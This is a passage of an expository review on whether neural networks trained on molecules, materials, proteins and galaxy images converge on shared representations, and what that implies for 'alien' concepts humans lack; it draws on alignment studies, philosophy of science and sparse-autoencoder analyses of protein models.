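The odds now rise only by a factor of about 2, roughly as much as they would with a single model. Agreement among 34 potentials is therefore weak evidence if they have even a modest chance of sharing a source of bias. Many of them share databases, and most were trained on data from the same version of DFT. Huh and colleagues add a sociological source of bias, since researchers often try to make systems that reason like humans, and designs that suit the available hardware spread more easily than others.

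MoLFormer and the Orb potentials come closest to meeting the independence condition. If their agreement on small molecules comes only from composition and common bonds, it still reflects a real fact about matter, which would favour the Platonic explanation over the shared-database one. However, even an untrained network's representations can reflect composition, so the agreement might come more from the test inputs than from anything the models learned.

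### Why training might lead to one solution

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, every task and training example is a constraint, and the more constraints there are, the fewer representations satisfy them all. For example, a model that only has to predict a molecule's size can treat ethanol and dimethyl ether alike, but it must separate them if it also has to predict boiling points. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it and to find something close to it. Third, networks favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with size, which would stop large networks from using their extra capacity to fit the same data in complicated and different ways.

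These reasons are plausible, but they apply unevenly to models of matter. A potential trained on 100 million structures satisfies many constraints, but all of them concern energies and the forces and stresses that follow from them. These constraints limit its embeddings only indirectly, through its predictions. The capacity argument assumes that there is one best representation, which is part of what convergence is supposed to show. For one battery material, a PET potential trained from scratch predicted energies slightly better than fine-tuned PET potentials did, even though its embeddings differed from theirs. Simplicity also depends on the architecture, since a function that is simple for a graph network may be complicated for a transformer.

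All three reasons apply whether the labels are true or false, so they are equally reasons to expect potentials to converge on the errors of DFT.

Huh and colleagues also offer a proof for an idealised world, which consists of separate events that people can observe as pictures, words or measurements. It covers contrastive learners, networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Under mild conditions, the inner product of two embeddings in such a network approaches the following quantity, plus a constant:

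K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each occurs 10 per cent of the time and they occur together 5 per cent of the time, K = log(0.05 / 0.01), or about 1.6. Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. Replacing pictures with descriptions changes the names of the events but none of the probabilities, so a vision model and a language model arrive at the same table K.

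The proof strictly holds only when observations match events one to one. For other cases, Huh and colleagues suggest that the information the two inputs share limits their alignment. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did align better with the pictures they described. Strings and coordinates in QM9 come close to the one-to-one condition, but proteins do not, because many different sequences fold into nearly the same shape. More importantly, the proof applies to models that learn which observations occur together. The 34 potentials that provide most of the evidence on matter learn energies instead, so the proof does not cover them.

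### When equal predictions fix an embedding

A more general question is whether two models that make the same predictions must have similar embeddings. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that choose among a fixed set of outputs, such as the next word or the class of a picture. These models compute the probability of output y for input x as:

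p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the embedding, g(y) is a list of the same length that the model learns for each output, and the sum runs over all outputs y′. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their embeddings and output lists vary in every direction of the space (the diversity condition), then their embeddings satisfy f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A. A linear map can therefore reconstruct either model's embeddings exactly from the other's. An input's nearest neighbours may still differ between the two models, because A can stretch some directions much more than others.

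Real models never give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar embeddings. Their construction can be illustrated with five classes of molecule spaced evenly around a circle. Model A orders them alcohols, amines, acids, esters, ketones, and model B orders them alcohols, acids, ketones, amines, esters. In both, each embedding has length 1 and points the same way as the output list for its class, which has length 10. Both models then give the correct class a probability of 99.8 per cent. Yet the alcohols are next to amines and ketones in model A but next to acids and esters in model B, and no other class keeps either of its neighbours. Increasing the length of the output lists brings the two models' predictions arbitrarily close together without moving the embeddings.

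This also happens in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and found that some models that performed about equally well had substantially different embeddings. On synthetic data, wider networks had more similar embeddings, in line with the capacity argument. They also define a stricter distance between two models' predictions, based on how log-probabilities vary, and prove that the models' embeddings must be similar when this distance is small.

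Models of matter can differ more than the theorem allows. ESM2 predicts from a set of 20 amino acids and a few special symbols, but its embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. The output lists for so few symbols cannot vary in that many directions, so the diversity condition fails. Two such models could make identical predictions from quite different embeddings. A potential that computes the energy as a weighted sum, w · e, constrains its embeddings even less, because its prediction depends on a single direction in the embedding.

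This result both helps and hurts the Platonic argument. Accurate predictions do not require similar embeddings, so the similarity that researchers find needs some further explanation. But this also means that accuracy alone is no reason to expect models to converge on one representation, and architecture or a bias towards simple solutions could explain the similarity as well as the structure of matter could.

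### Likeness from a hidden structure

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a common structure behind the data could make separate models alike even if the models shared no data. They used artificial languages whose structure they controlled. Each sentence starts as one symbol, which expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, and so on until there are 16 words. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels of this tree but have their own rules and symbols below. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same upper tree but no words in common.

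The team trained one transformer on each language and compared their embeddings of translated sentences. A sentence and its translation had similar neighbours in the two sets of embeddings. This agreement was clearest in the middle layers and fell near the output, where each network has to produce words in its own language. It was stronger when the languages shared more levels. In a single network trained on both languages, agreement also grew with the amount of training data, as the network learned rules higher up the tree.

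This is good evidence that a shared hidden structure can cause alignment. The separate transformers had the same design and training task, which may explain some of their similarity. But the design stayed the same while the number of shared levels changed, so the hidden structure must also have had an effect. The experiment does not show what the hidden structure is in real data. In PubChem it could be the rules of chemical bonding or the habits of the chemists who chose which compounds to make.

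Bangachev and colleagues propose a statistical model of what different networks share:

f(X) = A (Z(X) ⊙ M) + η

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros, mostly zeros, that records which attributes input X has, such as an oxygen–hydrogen group or a ring. M contains the weight that a particular network gives to each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A turns the result into that network's own coordinates, and η is noise. All networks share Z, but each has its own A, M and η. When the noise is low and the attributes point in nearly separate directions, whether two inputs are neighbours depends largely on how many attributes they share, while their exact distance depends on the weights. The model therefore explains why networks might share the same neighbours but differ in overall geometry, as the Aristotelian hypothesis holds.

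To test this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract such attributes from pictures and text. The extracted features often aligned better across models than the full embeddings did. This supports the idea that networks share a set of attributes, but it does not show that the attributes belong to the world, because the model assumes that Z depends on the input alone. Attributes that people made prominent in the training data could produce the same result.

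### Structural realism and Newman's objection

Philosophers of science have long debated whether the success of a theory shows that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes the realist argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Opponents point to successful theories that scientists later abandoned, such as the theory that light is a wave in an elastic ether. In 1989 John Worrall proposed structural realism to accept both points. When Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field replaced Fresnel's ether theory, much of the mathematical form survived, but the ether did not. Worrall's view is that we should believe in the structure that successful theories describe and suspend belief about the nature of the things that have it.

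The same entry gives an example from chemistry that resembles shared neighbours in embeddings. Chemists once believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and Lavoisier explained burning with oxygen instead. The two theories differ on what exists, but both treat combustion, respiration and the calcination of metals (heating them until they turn to powder) as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. Two networks with different internal coordinates could likewise represent the same relationships in matter.

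But the argument from success is weaker for potentials than for theories. Training adjusts a potential until it reproduces DFT energies, so its success on similar crystals is unsurprising. For this reason, many realists apply the argument only to theories that correctly predicted something new. The closest equivalent for a potential is accuracy on unfamiliar matter, and nearly all the potentials did poorly on OMol25.

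Structural realism also faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that we can know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose all we know is that some relation divides six things into two groups of three. This is true of any six things, whether they are molecules or planets, because we can always define a relation that groups them that way. We therefore learn little more from a claim about bare structure than how many things there are. Frigg and Votsis (2011) call this the most notable objection to the view that we know only structure. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis replies that Newman's charge of triviality does not show that structural claims are uninformative. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), a post on the blog M-Phi, corrects a common exaggeration of the objection. The structural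 version of a theory must still fit the observations, and only what it claims beyond that reduces to a count of things.

The objection does not apply to alignment scores, because researchers know which embedding belongs to which substance. The score depends on whether a substance such as ethanol has the same neighbours in both models. Shuffling only the pairing between the two sets of embeddings lowers the score to chance. A score well above chance therefore reflects more than bare structure.

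This reply works for the similarity between two models, because nearness in each model's embedding space is a specific relation. It does not automatically work for the similarity between a model and the world. Any embedding of known molecules exactly mirrors some relation among them, even if that relation is only having nearby embeddings in that model. Anyone who claims that a model captures the structure of matter has to name a physical relation, such as similar energies or similar bonding, and check whether the embeddings follow it.

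### What an embedding is about

An embedding that correlates strongly with one physical quantity may correlate equally strongly with several others. Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren develop this point in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. A brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog also occurs with a certain pattern of light on the retina, and sometimes with a horse in bad light. Correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents dogs, the pattern of light, or anything that is either a dog or a horse in bad light. Under the last interpretation, taking a horse in bad light for a dog would not be an error.

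Models of matter have the same problem. A direction in a string model's embeddings may correlate with both the number of carbon atoms and the length of the string. A potential's embedding may correlate with both a crystal's true energy and its DFT energy. These energies differ for compounds whose magnetic moments are set up in the wrong arrangement in OMat24. If two potentials agree about such a compound, their agreement doesn't show whether they represent the true energy or the DFT energy.

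One reply comes from teleosemantic theories of representation, on which a state represents whatever its function is to track. In organisms, that function comes from evolution. Landau and Keren draw on Nicholas Shea, who allows that it can also come from learning and feedback, so artificial systems can have representations too. They recommend studying how later parts of a network use an embedding and how that use contributes to success or failure at a task.

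This approach is sensible, but for potentials it may not lead to the Platonic conclusion. Training rewards a potential for matching DFT, so by this standard its embeddings would represent DFT energies. They might come to represent real energies if developers selected or corrected potentials by comparing them with experiments.

Landau and Keren also regard the finding that wide networks can score high by chance as a practical form of the disjunction problem. But the two problems are different, because calibration can remove chance agreement, while string length and carbon count would remain correlated even in a perfectly calibrated comparison. Separating length from carbon count requires inputs that vary only one of them, such as the same molecule written in several ways.

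### The process that produced the data

Landau and Keren describe a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generated their observations. For scientific data, this includes matter, the instruments and calculations that describe it, and the people who decide what to study.

For a model that predicts the next symbol, human choices are part of the target. The probability that a molecule x appears in a database is roughly:

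P(x) ∝ n(x) · s(x)

Here n(x) stands for how readily nature or a laboratory can produce the molecule, and s(x) for the chance that someone produces and records it. Suppose two ring systems are equally easy to make, but chemists record one ten times as often because it is common in drugs. A good model of the database will give that one ten times the probability of the other. Two such models would agree and match the database, but their probabilities would be wrong as a measure of how easily the rings form.

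Human choices determine which structures a potential trains on and therefore where it is accurate, but the energy of each structure doesn't depend on how popular the structure is. Humans influence the labels mainly through the approximations in DFT. Agreement between potentials is therefore less likely to reflect the habits of chemists than agreement between string models or protein language models, but more likely to reflect the errors of a single method of calculation.

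This modest reading fits most of the evidence, including the effects of species sampling on protein models. It is also close to one interpretation that Huh and colleagues allow, in which the Platonic reality is the joint distribution of observations. But almost any agreement between models trained on real data would fit this reading, because such agreement reflects something about how the data arose. It is more useful to ask how much of the agreement follows physical properties that researchers can determine by other means.

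### Galaxies with known properties

Astronomers can address that question because they often have several independent observations of the same galaxy. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models, ranging from about ten million parameters to tens of billions. Most were trained on everyday pictures and text, and only two were specific to astronomy. The models received images of the same galaxies from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, the James Webb Space Telescope and the Legacy Surveys. A separate model received spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength.

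The team then fitted a linear readout from the embeddings to each of three physical properties of 45,000 galaxies and recorded its R². The properties were redshift (how much the expansion of space has stretched a galaxy's light, which indicates its distance), the total mass of the galaxy's stars, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass.

Models that recovered the properties better also overlapped more in which galaxies they placed close together. When models of adjacent sizes within a family were compared, the rank correlation between R² and neighbour overlap was 0.68 to 0.72, depending on the survey. When each model was compared with all the others, it was 0.46 for R² on Webb images and 0.43 on Subaru images. CKA, the global score, showed no significant trend in either comparison. Both neighbour overlap and CKA were corrected for chance by shuffling.

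In another test, the team removed the directions that encode the three properties from the embeddings of 21 pairs of models. Alignment fell in every pair, but removing random directions did not lower it. This result goes further than the studies of matter because it links the agreement between models to specific physical quantities.

The three properties used as the external reference come from fitting template spectra to measured brightness, so they depend on astronomers' models of galaxies. Those models do not depend on the neural networks, however. Borrell and colleagues also found agreement between image models and the spectrum model. They argue that only shared physics can explain it, because images and spectra have essentially no low-level statistics in common. This claim is too strong, since a galaxy's colour in an image depends on the same light that its spectrum records.

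The results also reflect which galaxies the telescope can detect. Distant galaxies look fainter, so a survey mostly detects the bright, massive ones. Mass therefore rises with redshift in the sample, and the directions for mass and redshift point partly the same way in all the models. Nearly all the models had little or no training on galaxies, so they are very unlikely to have learned this bias there. It probably came from the galaxies used to fit the readouts. A physical reference can therefore introduce its own selection effect.

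The trend with size was mixed. The first version of *The Platonic Universe*, by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, reported that alignment generally increases with model capacity. In the current version, neighbour overlap rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons, but in only 9 of 27 for the DINOv3 family. The smaller DINOv3 models were trained to imitate one large teacher model. As their size increased, they became more like the teacher and less like other families, although they recovered the physical properties at least as well. Models can therefore become more accurate while becoming less similar to other models.

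*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, tested whether agreement is enough for scientific use. The team examined every layer of 36 models and found significant neighbour agreement in at least one layer for all 139 comparisons between surveys. They then fitted a linear readout for redshift on the embeddings of one survey and applied it unchanged to those of another. Within a survey, the readouts had an average R² of 0.50. Between Subaru and Webb images, every readout scored below 0, with a median of −1.43, which is worse than always guessing the average redshift.

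This test is more demanding than neighbour overlap, because rotating all the embeddings from one survey leaves the overlap unchanged but can ruin a readout's predictions. A readout that was perfect apart from a constant error of about 1.6 standard deviations would also score −1.43. The failure therefore shows that the two surveys' embeddings do not encode redshift in the same coordinates, but they may still contain the same information about it. Similarly, in Doshi and colleagues' artificial languages, a readout for one language worked on the other only if the training data included enough mixed sentences, however similar the neighbours were.

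Duraphe and colleagues report another result that is harder to reconcile with the idea that shared physics produces the agreement. When they statistically removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, the neighbour agreement remained largely intact. The models must also share something else, which could be other physical properties, such as a galaxy's shape, or visual features with little physical meaning. The team also compared the layer with the best agreement between surveys to the layer that best predicted physical properties. The layer chosen for agreement predicted those properties worse in all eight comparisons.

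The studies of matter include no close equivalent of these tests. Edamadaka and colleagues ranked potentials by how well they reproduced DFT energies, so the trend they found could reflect convergence on DFT rather than on matter. Measured heats of formation, which exist for many common compounds, could serve as a separate reference. Researchers could compare potentials that match DFT equally well and check whether those closer to the measurements also align more with one another. They could then remove the directions that predict the measured values, as Borrell and colleagues did for galaxies, and see how much of the alignment disappears.

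## What convergence implies for alien concepts

Models that agree with each other might still divide up matter in ways no chemist does. An alien concept here means a way of grouping things that a model uses but that humans lack or could not acquire.

### Kinds of alien concept

Humans lack many concepts that they could easily learn. For example, chemists had no numerical scale of electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts shared electrons) until Linus Pauling proposed one in 1932, and first-year students now learn it.

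A concept that humans could not acquire would be much stranger. Suppose a potential groups crystals by a rule that depends on forty bond lengths and angles at once, and no shorter rule gives the same groups. A chemist could use the potential to find a new crystal's group, but that may not mean the chemist has the concept. Chemists use other quantities they cannot calculate in their heads, such as orbital energies, but they can define them and explain what raises or lowers them. A reasonable standard is that people have acquired a concept when they can reason with it in this way, using any software they like.

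Unreadable embeddings are not evidence of alien concepts, because many of them may only contain familiar concepts in an unfamiliar encoding. For example, an interatomic potential might encode whether an atom is a halogen as a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the atom's embedding. Nobody could see this by reading the numbers, even though chemists already know the concept.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

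The argument against alien concepts is that if capable models converge because matter has a certain structure, and human concepts reflect the same structure, then the models' concepts should be ones that humans have or can learn. The fullest version of this argument is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher.

The forum page *Natural Abstraction* divides the hypothesis into claims about the world and about minds. The claim about the world is that the information about a system that matters far away from it can be summarized much more briefly than the whole system can be described. The claims about minds are that these summaries are the high-level concepts humans typically use, and that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth adds that something like the claim about the world must often be true for science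 to work as it does.

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity. A thermometer across the room responds to almost none of this detail. Any small sample of the air gives the same temperature, so observers who examine different samples can arrive at the same concept of temperature.

The hypothesis allows for concepts that humans happen to lack. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but can learn it from a few examples. Concepts that humans could not learn should be rare, although a much larger mind might track more detail than a human can.

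Critics objected in 2023, among other things, that the theory concerns information and leaves out how a mind encodes it. A good cipher preserves all the information in a message, but the encrypted message is useless to anyone without the key. Two systems could likewise hold the same information about a crystal but be unable to convert one encoding into the other.

Another objection is that the abstractions depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two atoms are always on the same side of a surface. If we describe them by their two positions, we can infer the side from either one, so the side counts as shared information. If we instead use their midpoint and separation, we can infer the side only from the midpoint, and nothing is shared. Physicists use both descriptions. Defenders reply that physical influence is local, which strongly favours variables that each describe one small region.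 This is plausible for many systems, but it does not explain why the midpoint is so often the more useful variable.

The critics also wanted more experiments. Shallow Review's directory entry *Natural abstractions* lists Huh and colleagues' paper as an output of this line of research. The comparisons of scientific models could count as further tests, but they test only whether neural networks share abstractions with one another. The argument against alien concepts also depends on humans sharing those abstractions.

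### Agreement that leaves humans out

The comparisons of potentials did not measure how chemists group the same substances, so potentials could align closely with one another and still all differ from chemists in the same way. For example, potentials trained on OMat24 might all group magnetic compounds by the energy they have when all their magnetic moments point the same way. Chemists would have little use for this grouping, because some of the compounds never take that arrangement. Humans would lack this concept, although it can be explained in one sentence.

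Li and Walsh's potentials arranged the elements much as the periodic table does, which is some evidence of overlap with human concepts. A direct test would be to show chemists three molecules at a time, ask which two are most alike, and compare their answers with the distances between the molecules in each model. If potentials agreed with one another on 80 per cent of the questions and with chemists on only 50 per cent, they would share something that chemists do not use. The rate at which chemists agree with one another would be the ceiling for how well a model could be expected to match them.

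Convergence among models is better evidence about how many alien concepts there are than about whether any exist. If models converge, they might all share the same few alien concepts instead of each having its own.

### Groupings that match only on the data

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and first examined before a certain date, or that is blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, even though they imply different colors for emeralds first examined later.

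The same problem arises for the molecules in QM9, which have at most nine heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen). Call a molecule an "alcomine" if it has at most nine heavy atoms and a hydroxyl group, or more than nine heavy atoms and an amine group. Within QM9, the alcomines are exactly the molecules with a hydroxyl group. A model that used this concept could therefore give every QM9 molecule the same embedding as a model that used the ordinary one, and every alignment score between them on QM9 would be 1. But the two models would classify decanol differently, because it has a hydroxyl group but is not an alcomine: it has eleven heavy atoms and no amine group.

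In chemistry, for example, "noble gas" and "element that forms no compounds" seemed to cover the same elements until 1962, when Neil Bartlett made a compound of xenon. Before that, two chemists who each used a different one of these groupings would have agreed about every known element.

Networks tend to learn simple solutions, so they are unlikely to learn a concept that seems as contrived as "alcomine". But Goodman pointed out that what looks contrived depends on the terms one starts with. If "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" are the basic terms, the definition of "green" has to mention a date. He proposed that people should rely on terms with a long record of successful predictions. A network's record differs from a chemist's, so a grouping that is simple for the network may seem odd to the chemist.

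There may be no fact about which of two such concepts a model has. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person. Nicholas Shea holds that the copy's internal states would have no settled content at first, but would acquire it as the copy learned from feedback. A model trained only on QM9 never gets feedback that separates "alcomine" from "has an oxygen–hydrogen group", so by Shea's standard its internal state may not represent one rather than the other.

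Two models can give molecules the same neighbours and still group them into different concepts, even when both models have seen all the molecules. Suppose both arrange the straight-chain alkanes in a line by length, starting with methane. One model could use a boundary between butane and pentane, which separates gases from liquids at room temperature. The other could use a boundary between heptane and octane, which matches no distinction that chemists commonly draw. Both boundaries are compatible with the same arrangement, so researchers have to examine how a model's later layers or readout treat the embeddings to find out which one it uses.

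### Translation as a criterion

One could instead say that two systems have different concepts when nobody can translate between them. Davidson argued against this idea in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He reasoned that if an activity resisted all translation, we would have no grounds for calling it a language. If only part of it resisted, we would have to interpret the rest by assuming that the speakers are mostly right about the world. Any remaining mismatch could then be a difference in concepts or in beliefs, and nothing would settle which. Davidson concluded that it makes no clear sense to say either that people have different conceptual schemes or that everyone shares one. The first conclusion is awkward for claims about alien concepts, and the second is just as awkward for the Platonic hypothesis.

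Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson's argument in 1986 by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could use the same argument to conclude that no concepts are beyond their reach, and they would be wrong. The objection is strong because it shows that a concept can exist even if we can't recognise it.

Thomas Kuhn distinguished translating a language from learning it. A historian can learn to use "phlogiston" as eighteenth-century chemists did, although no modern term fits all of its uses. This distinction separates the two kinds of alien concept. If translation fails, humans may just lack the concept. Learning must also fail before there is reason to think that they could not acquire it.

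Davidson's difficulty with partial translation is also less severe for neural networks than for speakers. Researchers can run a potential on any structure, alter its embeddings and see how its predictions change. This gives them evidence unavailable to an interpreter of human speech, though it doesn't always distinguish an odd concept from a mistake.

The closest thing to a failed translation between embeddings is the part of one model's embedding that a fitted map cannot reconstruct from another's. Between potentials with different designs, this part was about 14 per cent of the variance, even with local maps. Some of it may reflect concepts that only one model has, and some may be noise. A low error would not rule out such concepts, because a concept may account for very little variance.

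### Translation without matched pairs

Fitting such a map requires matched pairs, meaning embeddings of the same atom from both models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, mapped between text-embedding models without matched pairs. Their method has to match two sets of embeddings by shape alone, which can work only if the shape is distinctive. If three texts form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 in both models, only one matching preserves the distances, but if the triangle is equilateral, all six matchings preserve them and the distances can't show which is correct.

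The method, vec2vec, sends each model's embeddings through a small network into a common space and from there into the other model's space. Since it has no correct translations to learn from, training pursues four indirect goals:

- Another network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding sent into the common space and back should return unchanged.
- So should an embedding sent into the other model's space and back.
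- Translation should preserve the inner products between embeddings.

For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on one model's embeddings of a million short passages and the other model's embeddings of a million different passages. They then translated one model's embeddings of new texts into the other's space and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same text. For models built on different base networks, the nearest embedding matched in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. For one pair, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to about 0 when they dropped the training goal of preserving inner products.

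This is impressive evidence that the text models share more than a few neighbours. Translation worked much less well on medical records, where accuracy for models with different base networks ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. It was also unreliable between text models and CLIP, which learned partly from images, with results from 0 to 72 per cent. Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to models with the same training objective and type of data, so it does not cover pairs such as a string model and a potential, or ESM2 and ProteinMPNN. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task.

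No one seems to have published such a test between separately trained scientific models. The closest work, *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026), describes a single model trained jointly on several kinds of scientific data. Given the amino acids that line a protein pocket, the model writes each one as a SMILES string with high accuracy. But its training data included examples of this task, and because there are only 20 standard amino acids, it could succeed by memorising a string for each.

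Potentials would be a good starting point because they take the same type of input and have nearly the same objective. Researchers could embed one set of atoms with MACE and a different set with PET-MAD, train the translator, and test it on new atoms. The amount of data should not be an obstacle. With a million embeddings from one text model and 50,000 from the other, vec2vec reached 81 per cent, although it reached only 1 per cent when the second model supplied 10,000.

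The test would have to compare atoms of the same element. Suppose 1,000 of 8,192 test atoms are oxygen. A translator that matched only the elements would rank the correct oxygen atom about 500th on average, compared with about 4,096th for random guessing. This would look like a large improvement even though the translator could not tell one oxygen atom from another.

Successful translation would show that the two potentials share concepts, but not that humans share them. Showing that would require at least one side of the translation to be something people understand.

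### The claim that language is the endpoint

If all models converged towards the structure of language, they would end up close to human concepts, and alien concepts would be less likely. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue for this convergence in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, based on 58 models: 29 that process language, 22 that process images and seven that process point clouds (sets of points on the surface of a 3D object).

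To test how images align towards language, they took each picture's caption and found its ten nearest captions in a language model. For each of the ten pictures those captions belong to, they then found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model. They counted the test as a success if the original picture was among the pictures found. To test the opposite direction, they swapped the two models.

| Types of input | Towards the second type | Towards the first type | Gap |
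|---|---|---|---|
| Point clouds and language | 0.628 | 0.598 | 0.030 |
| Images and language | 0.577 | 0.566 | 0.010 |
| Point clouds and images | 0.720 | 0.674 | 0.046 |

Language has only a small advantage over images, but it appeared in 530 of 638 pairs of models. Zhang, Shao and colleagues infer that the other types of data converge on language. They also found that language models' representations are more similar to one another than those of vision or point cloud models are.

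The gap did not grow with model size, which is a serious problem for the claim. If the models were approaching language, they should get closer to it as they improve. A constant gap shows only that the two kinds of embedding space differ. That difference may be in how tightly the embeddings are packed, since the team's own simulations produced a gap when one set of artificial embeddings was more tightly packed than the other, with no language involved. Point clouds also leaned further towards images than towards language.

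Other choices may have inflated the results. The team reported the best score over all pairs of layers. A second directional measure gave the same direction for images and language but the opposite direction for point clouds and images, although differences in embedding length can distort that measure. The width of the language models' embeddings probably explains much of their high agreement, a CKA of 0.904. Neighbour overlap gave the same ranking without this distortion, but 16 of the 29 language models are versions of Qwen.

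The study also included no models of molecules, materials or proteins. For small molecules, general language models aligned with potentials only when they received SMILES strings. Even if scientific models did converge towards language models, their concepts would not necessarily be human ones, because nobody has shown that language models contain only concepts that people have.

### Unlabelled features in protein models

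Protein models allow a more direct search for alien concepts, because biologists have labelled millions of proteins in detail. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to break the embeddings of the smallest ESM2 model into 10,240 features per layer. It compared where each feature is active with where proteins are labelled with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, the curated part of the UniProt database. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a known concept, such as a binding site or a zinc finger. Only 46 of the network's own neurons did. When the network's weights were shuffled, no features matched a biological concept beyond single amino acids, so the matches come from what ESM2 learned.

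But Swiss-Prot accounted for fewer than 20 per cent of the features across layers. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a protein-folding language model, used a much larger set of 9,276 concepts and still labelled only 21.3 per cent of the features of ESM C. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) returned to the smallest ESM2 model and added descriptions of local backbone shape, short sequence motifs and position in the chain.

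| Source | Model | Descriptions used | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM2 (8 million parameters) | 433 Swiss-Prot concepts | under 20% |
| *RumiFold* | ESM C | 9,276 Swiss-Prot concepts | 21.3% |
| Setlur and colleagues | ESM2 (8 million parameters) | Database labels for whole proteins | about 56% |
| Setlur and colleagues | ESM2 (8 million parameters) | Residue-level labels, shape, motifs and position | 87–95% |

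The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a match. Simon and Zou required a score above 0.5 on a scale that combines how often a feature is right when it is active with how many instances of the concept it finds. Setlur and colleagues required only that a description predict a feature's activity significantly better than chance. A typical feature is active on about 1 per cent of residues, so a description can pass this test and still be wrong about most of the residues it picks out. Their shape description is also a trained classifier that combines 44 measurements, so it can link a feature to local shape without giving biologists a concept they could use.

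Still, an unmatched feature need not be alien, because sometimes the database is incomplete. One of Simon and Zou's features is active at a particular position in a motif called the Nudix box. It was also strongly active in one protein that wasn't labeled with the motif in Swiss-Prot but does have it, according to another database, InterPro.

In other cases, biologists know the pattern but Swiss-Prot has no label for it. For example, one feature responds to a type of helix built from repeats of six amino acids. Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, describe 1,200 features from examples, then use the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would respond to other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72, and the descriptions worked almost as well for features without a good Swiss-Prot match. This suggests that people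 could put many of the unlabelled features into words, although Claude also received information about each protein and may sometimes have relied on the name of the protein's family.

Features can also divide a familiar concept more finely than the labels do. Three features in one cluster respond to different parts of the binding site in kinases, a family of enzymes. The number of features therefore doesn't measure the number of concepts, and it depends on how many features researchers set the autoencoder to find. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), for example, uses 16,384 features for a model with 6 billion parameters, only 1.6 times as many as Simon and Zou used for a model with 8 million.

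Conversely, only 61 of 389 known domains, motifs, binding sites and active sites had a dedicated feature in *RumiFold*'s analysis of ESM C. The model may still represent the others through combinations of features. An autoencoder can also miss concepts altogether, and the one for *RumiFold*'s own folding model left 9 per cent of the variance unexplained.

Some unlabelled features are probably common to several models. Steenwyk matched 78 per cent of features between ESM2 and ESM3. If that figure and Simon and Zou's both applied to the same set of features, more than half of those features would be shared between models and missing from Swiss-Prot. The two studies used different features and criteria, so this is only a rough indication that protein models could share many features biologists have not labelled.

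Researchers could test whether such a feature is alien by trying to teach it to biologists. They could show the biologists proteins in which the feature is active and others in which it is not, then ask them to predict its activity in new proteins. If the biologists succeeded, the feature would be at most a concept that humans had lacked. If they failed after long practice, even with software, the feature might still be noise or an artefact of the autoencoder. It would be a serious candidate for a concept beyond human reach only if it also helped to predict laboratory measurements that known concepts could not.
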